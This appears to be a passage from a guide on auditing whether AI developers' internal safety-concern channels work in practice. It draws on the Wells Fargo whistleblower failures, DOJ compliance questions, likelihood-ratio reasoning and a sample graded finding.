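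An internal investigator had reached much the same conclusion in August 2004 and recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating sales goals. The report went to the chief auditor, an employment lawyer and personnel staff, among others. The directors found no evidence that anyone took it further. A memo to Carrie Tolstedt that December left out what the report said. Tolstedt later headed the whole branch business, and its heads of risk and personnel both reported to her.

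Bank examiners also missed the problem. According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), examiners asked Tolstedt in January 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints. She answered that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which were then investigated and dealt with. A high number of reports can be a good sign, but the OCC's reviewers found no evidence that the examiners looked into the cause. In a later examination, examiners concentrated on whether the whistleblowing process was adequate and raised no concerns about what staff were reporting. An escalation auditor could easily repeat this mistake by checking only that handlers answer calls and close files.

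Accounts differ on what Wells Fargo's board knew. The directors wrote that management first identified sales practices to them as a "noteworthy risk" in February 2014, after critical newspaper articles. The OCC's reviewers found that the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales abuses were the largest category of EthicsLine cases. Both can be true, because directors can see a figure regularly without anyone explaining that it is a warning. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* notes that four sitting directors oversaw the board's inquiry, so the inquiry's conclusions about the board deserve less weight.

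Several former Wells Fargo employees said the bank had fired them for speaking up. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, called the ethics line and emailed human resources in September 2013. *I called the Wells Fargo ethics line and was fired* (Egan, 2016) reports that the bank fired him eight days after the email, citing "excessive tardiness". A former personnel official told Egan that the bank watched people who complained until it found a fault, such as arriving two minutes late. The bank replied that it didn't tolerate retaliation, and declined to discuss why Bado had left.

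In April 2017, the US workplace regulator OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager who had reported suspected fraud to superiors and the ethics line, and to pay about $5.4 million (OSHA, 2017). The bank disagreed and said it would appeal. In July, a second OSHA order awarded $577,500 to a branch manager in Pomona (OSHA, 2017). A third order awarded more than $22 million to a senior manager who had also used the ethics line (Whistleblower Network News).

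When the directors reported in April 2017, the board's lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and unfinished. For the largest part of it, the bank's own employment lawyers read files on 885 people. Most or all of these people had either given their names to the EthicsLine hotline and faced disciplinary action within 12 months, or alleged retaliation in the press. Eight files raised "concerns". An auditor would expect a low number if there was little retaliation, but also if managers had recorded plausible excuses for it. The auditor could tell which was true only by comparing callers with staff who had never called the hotline.

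In January 2025 the OCC (2025) decided that the branch business's former risk officer and two former audit executives had failed to escalate the problem. All three later settled. The OCC fined the audit executives $100,000 and $50,000, and Banking Dive reported that the risk officer paid no fine.

### What US prosecutors ask

When US prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, they consider whether its compliance programme was real. The Justice Department first published guidance on this in 2017 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2024). The September 2024 edition, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), sets out three main questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and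 whether it works in practice.

The guidance is about misconduct, so an auditor has to adapt its questions on reporting systems:

| What prosecutors ask | A version for safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Have people used the anonymous channel? | Has anyone used it to question a test or a release? |
| Does the company test whether staff know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it? | Can members of the safety teams say who would receive their report? |
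| Who decides who investigates? | Could the designer of a disputed test choose its reviewer? |
| Does the company measure response times? | Did the decision-maker answer before the release? |
| Does the company treat people who reported internally differently when it disciplines those involved? | Is an engineer who reports their own testing mistake better off than one who hides it? |
| Does the company look for patterns across reports? | Have several people complained about the same deadline? |
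| Does the company test the hotline, for example by "tracking a report from start to finish"? | Can the company produce a complete trace of one difficult concern? |

Wells Fargo would have done well on the first question but badly on the one about patterns. Its personnel department held a great deal of information about sales abuses but had no way to combine and report on it.

The Justice Department says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula. They also give a developer only a limited incentive, because many safety concerns involve no crime. A separate department policy from March 2026 encourages companies to escalate reports properly, but it too concerns reports of misconduct, according to McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*.

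### Signs of a paper channel

Each of these signs should make an auditor suspicious, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can't name the channel | They take concerns to managers, who deal with them | Trace some concerns that staff raised with managers |
| No case ever changed a decision | There were few cases, or the first decisions were sound | Read the reasons decision-makers gave |
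| The handler reports to the person complained about | The company is small, and another route avoids that person | Send a simulated concern about that person |
| Serious concerns surface first in the press or in resignations | Leaders heard the concern and rejected it | Find out when it first reached a decision-maker |

The number of cases matters a lot for the second sign. If a quarter of the concerns in a working channel change a decision, four concerns in a row would change nothing 32% of the time (0.75⁴), but twelve in a row would change nothing only 3% of the time.

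### Concerns that surface in the press

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) described the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

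OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

This report is weak evidence that either company's channels had failed. Mills describes an open argument among staff, and senior people at both companies have voiced similar worries in public, so leaders had presumably heard the general concern. The fear about profits is partly a prediction about future decisions. An auditor could check it against past decisions, starting with the delay Anthropic mentioned. If the files show that a researcher's warning caused the delay, that is good evidence that the path works, but if management had planned the delay anyway, it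 is little evidence either way.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of its failures were growing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He also praised his former colleagues' intentions. KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that he wanted safety measures as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

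KOA also reports that OpenAI had recently delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said did not meet the company's safety standards. The delay shows that OpenAI can hold back a model, but not that Robinson was wrong about the culture. His resignation could equally mean that nobody with authority had listened to him or that leaders understood his argument and disagreed about how cautious to be. His exit interview and earlier messages might show which. Three of his colleagues lost their jobs in the same week or so, which may have made other staff less willing to raise concerns internally, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

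When a concern reaches the press, the auditor should look for the earliest internal record of it. If a decision-maker had answered it with reasons before publication, the path worked, and the source wasn't persuaded. If a handler had received it but not passed it on, the path failed. If there is no record, the source may have told a manager who wrote nothing down, or may never have raised it internally. The auditor must not try to identify the source, but can use an anonymous survey to ask all staff whether they raised the same concern internally and what happened.

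### Weighing the evidence

An auditor can weigh a piece of evidence by estimating how likely it would be if the channel worked and how likely it would be if the channel existed only on paper. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The auditor then multiplies the prior odds that the channel works by this ratio to get the updated odds.

A good written policy is only weak evidence that a channel works. If 95% of companies with working channels have a good policy, and so do 80% of companies whose channels exist only on paper, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. An auditor who started out 50% confident that the channel works would move only to 54%. AIWI thinks the developers that haven't published their policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. That is a reasonable guess, but a company with a good policy may also keep it private because its lawyers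 are cautious.

Simulated concerns can be far more informative. Suppose a working channel handles each one correctly 95% of the time and a paper channel 60% of the time. Ten passes out of ten are then about 99 times as likely with a working channel as with a paper one: (0.95 ÷ 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 99. An auditor who was initially 20% confident that the channel worked would end up 96% confident.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions:

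| Result or assumption | Ratio in favour of a working channel |
|---|---|
| Ten passes out of ten | 99 |
| Nine passes out of ten | 8 |
| Ten passes, but a paper channel would pass 80% of the time | 6 |
| Ten passes, with a 20% chance that a paper channel's handlers recognised all of them | 5 |
| Ten passes, and the handlers certainly recognised all of them | 1 |

The last two rows assume that handlers who recognise a test pass it 95% of the time, regardless of how they treat real concerns. If handlers have even a one-in-five chance of recognising a test, the ratio falls from 99 to 5, so an auditor gains more from checking whether they recognised the tests than from running ten more.

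The tests must also cover the kind of concern the audit is about. The EthicsLine might well have handled ten simulated reports about a colleague forging signatures correctly, but auditors would have learned nothing from this about how the bank treated complaints about its sales goals.

The same calculation applies to press disclosures. Suppose half of large developers with working channels would have a press disclosure in a given year, compared with 80% of those whose channels exist only on paper. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, so a disclosure would lower a 50% belief that the channel works to 38%.

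An auditor can multiply ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A survey and interviews with the same people shouldn't count as two independent pieces. All these percentages are guesses, so the auditor should write them down before seeing the results and check whether different guesses would change the conclusion. Wells Fargo's directors found that good headline results in staff surveys had contributed to the bank's failure to understand its problem. Someone who had asked beforehand how likely those results were at a bank with a bad sales culture might have relied on them less.

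### Grading the findings

The auditor should grade each kind of concern separately, since a single grade for the whole company would hide a problem like Wells Fargo's.

| Grade | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Working | Traced and simulated concerns reached a decision-maker intact and in time, including some that threatened a release |
| Working with minor faults | Some replies were late or records incomplete, but no serious concern missed its decision |
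| Unreliable | Some serious concerns got through and others didn't |
| On paper only | Serious concerns rarely or never got through, whatever the policy promises |
| Not established | There were too few cases, or the company refused access |

"Not established" is the right grade for a company that shows the auditor only its policy. Each finding also needs a statement of how confident the auditor is, because "unreliable" could rest on two lost concerns or on twenty. A sample finding for an invented developer might read:

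Concerns about weak safety tests don't reliably reach the release committee, so the auditor grades this channel unreliable, with high confidence that the fault exists and moderate confidence about how often it occurs. Staff raised 11 such concerns before four releases in 2026. Seven reached the committee before it decided. Compliance sent the other four to the team that had designed the disputed test, and that team closed them. The team may have resolved all four properly, but the auditor found a written answer to only one, and the committee's members said they hadn't heard of the other three. The auditor also submitted three simulated concerns about tests. Two reached the committee, and Compliance sent the third to the test's designers. Three simulated reports of misconduct all reached the right person, so this finding doesn't apply to misconduct. The head of Compliance replied that the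 designers understand their tests best. The auditor agrees that they should comment, but they shouldn't decide whether to close a concern about their own work. Compliance should send each of these concerns to an expert who didn't design the test, and give the committee the original text of any that remain open three days before a release. The auditor will trace every such concern from the next two releases and change the grade if all of them arrive in time. This finding doesn't assess whether any of the four models was safe to release.
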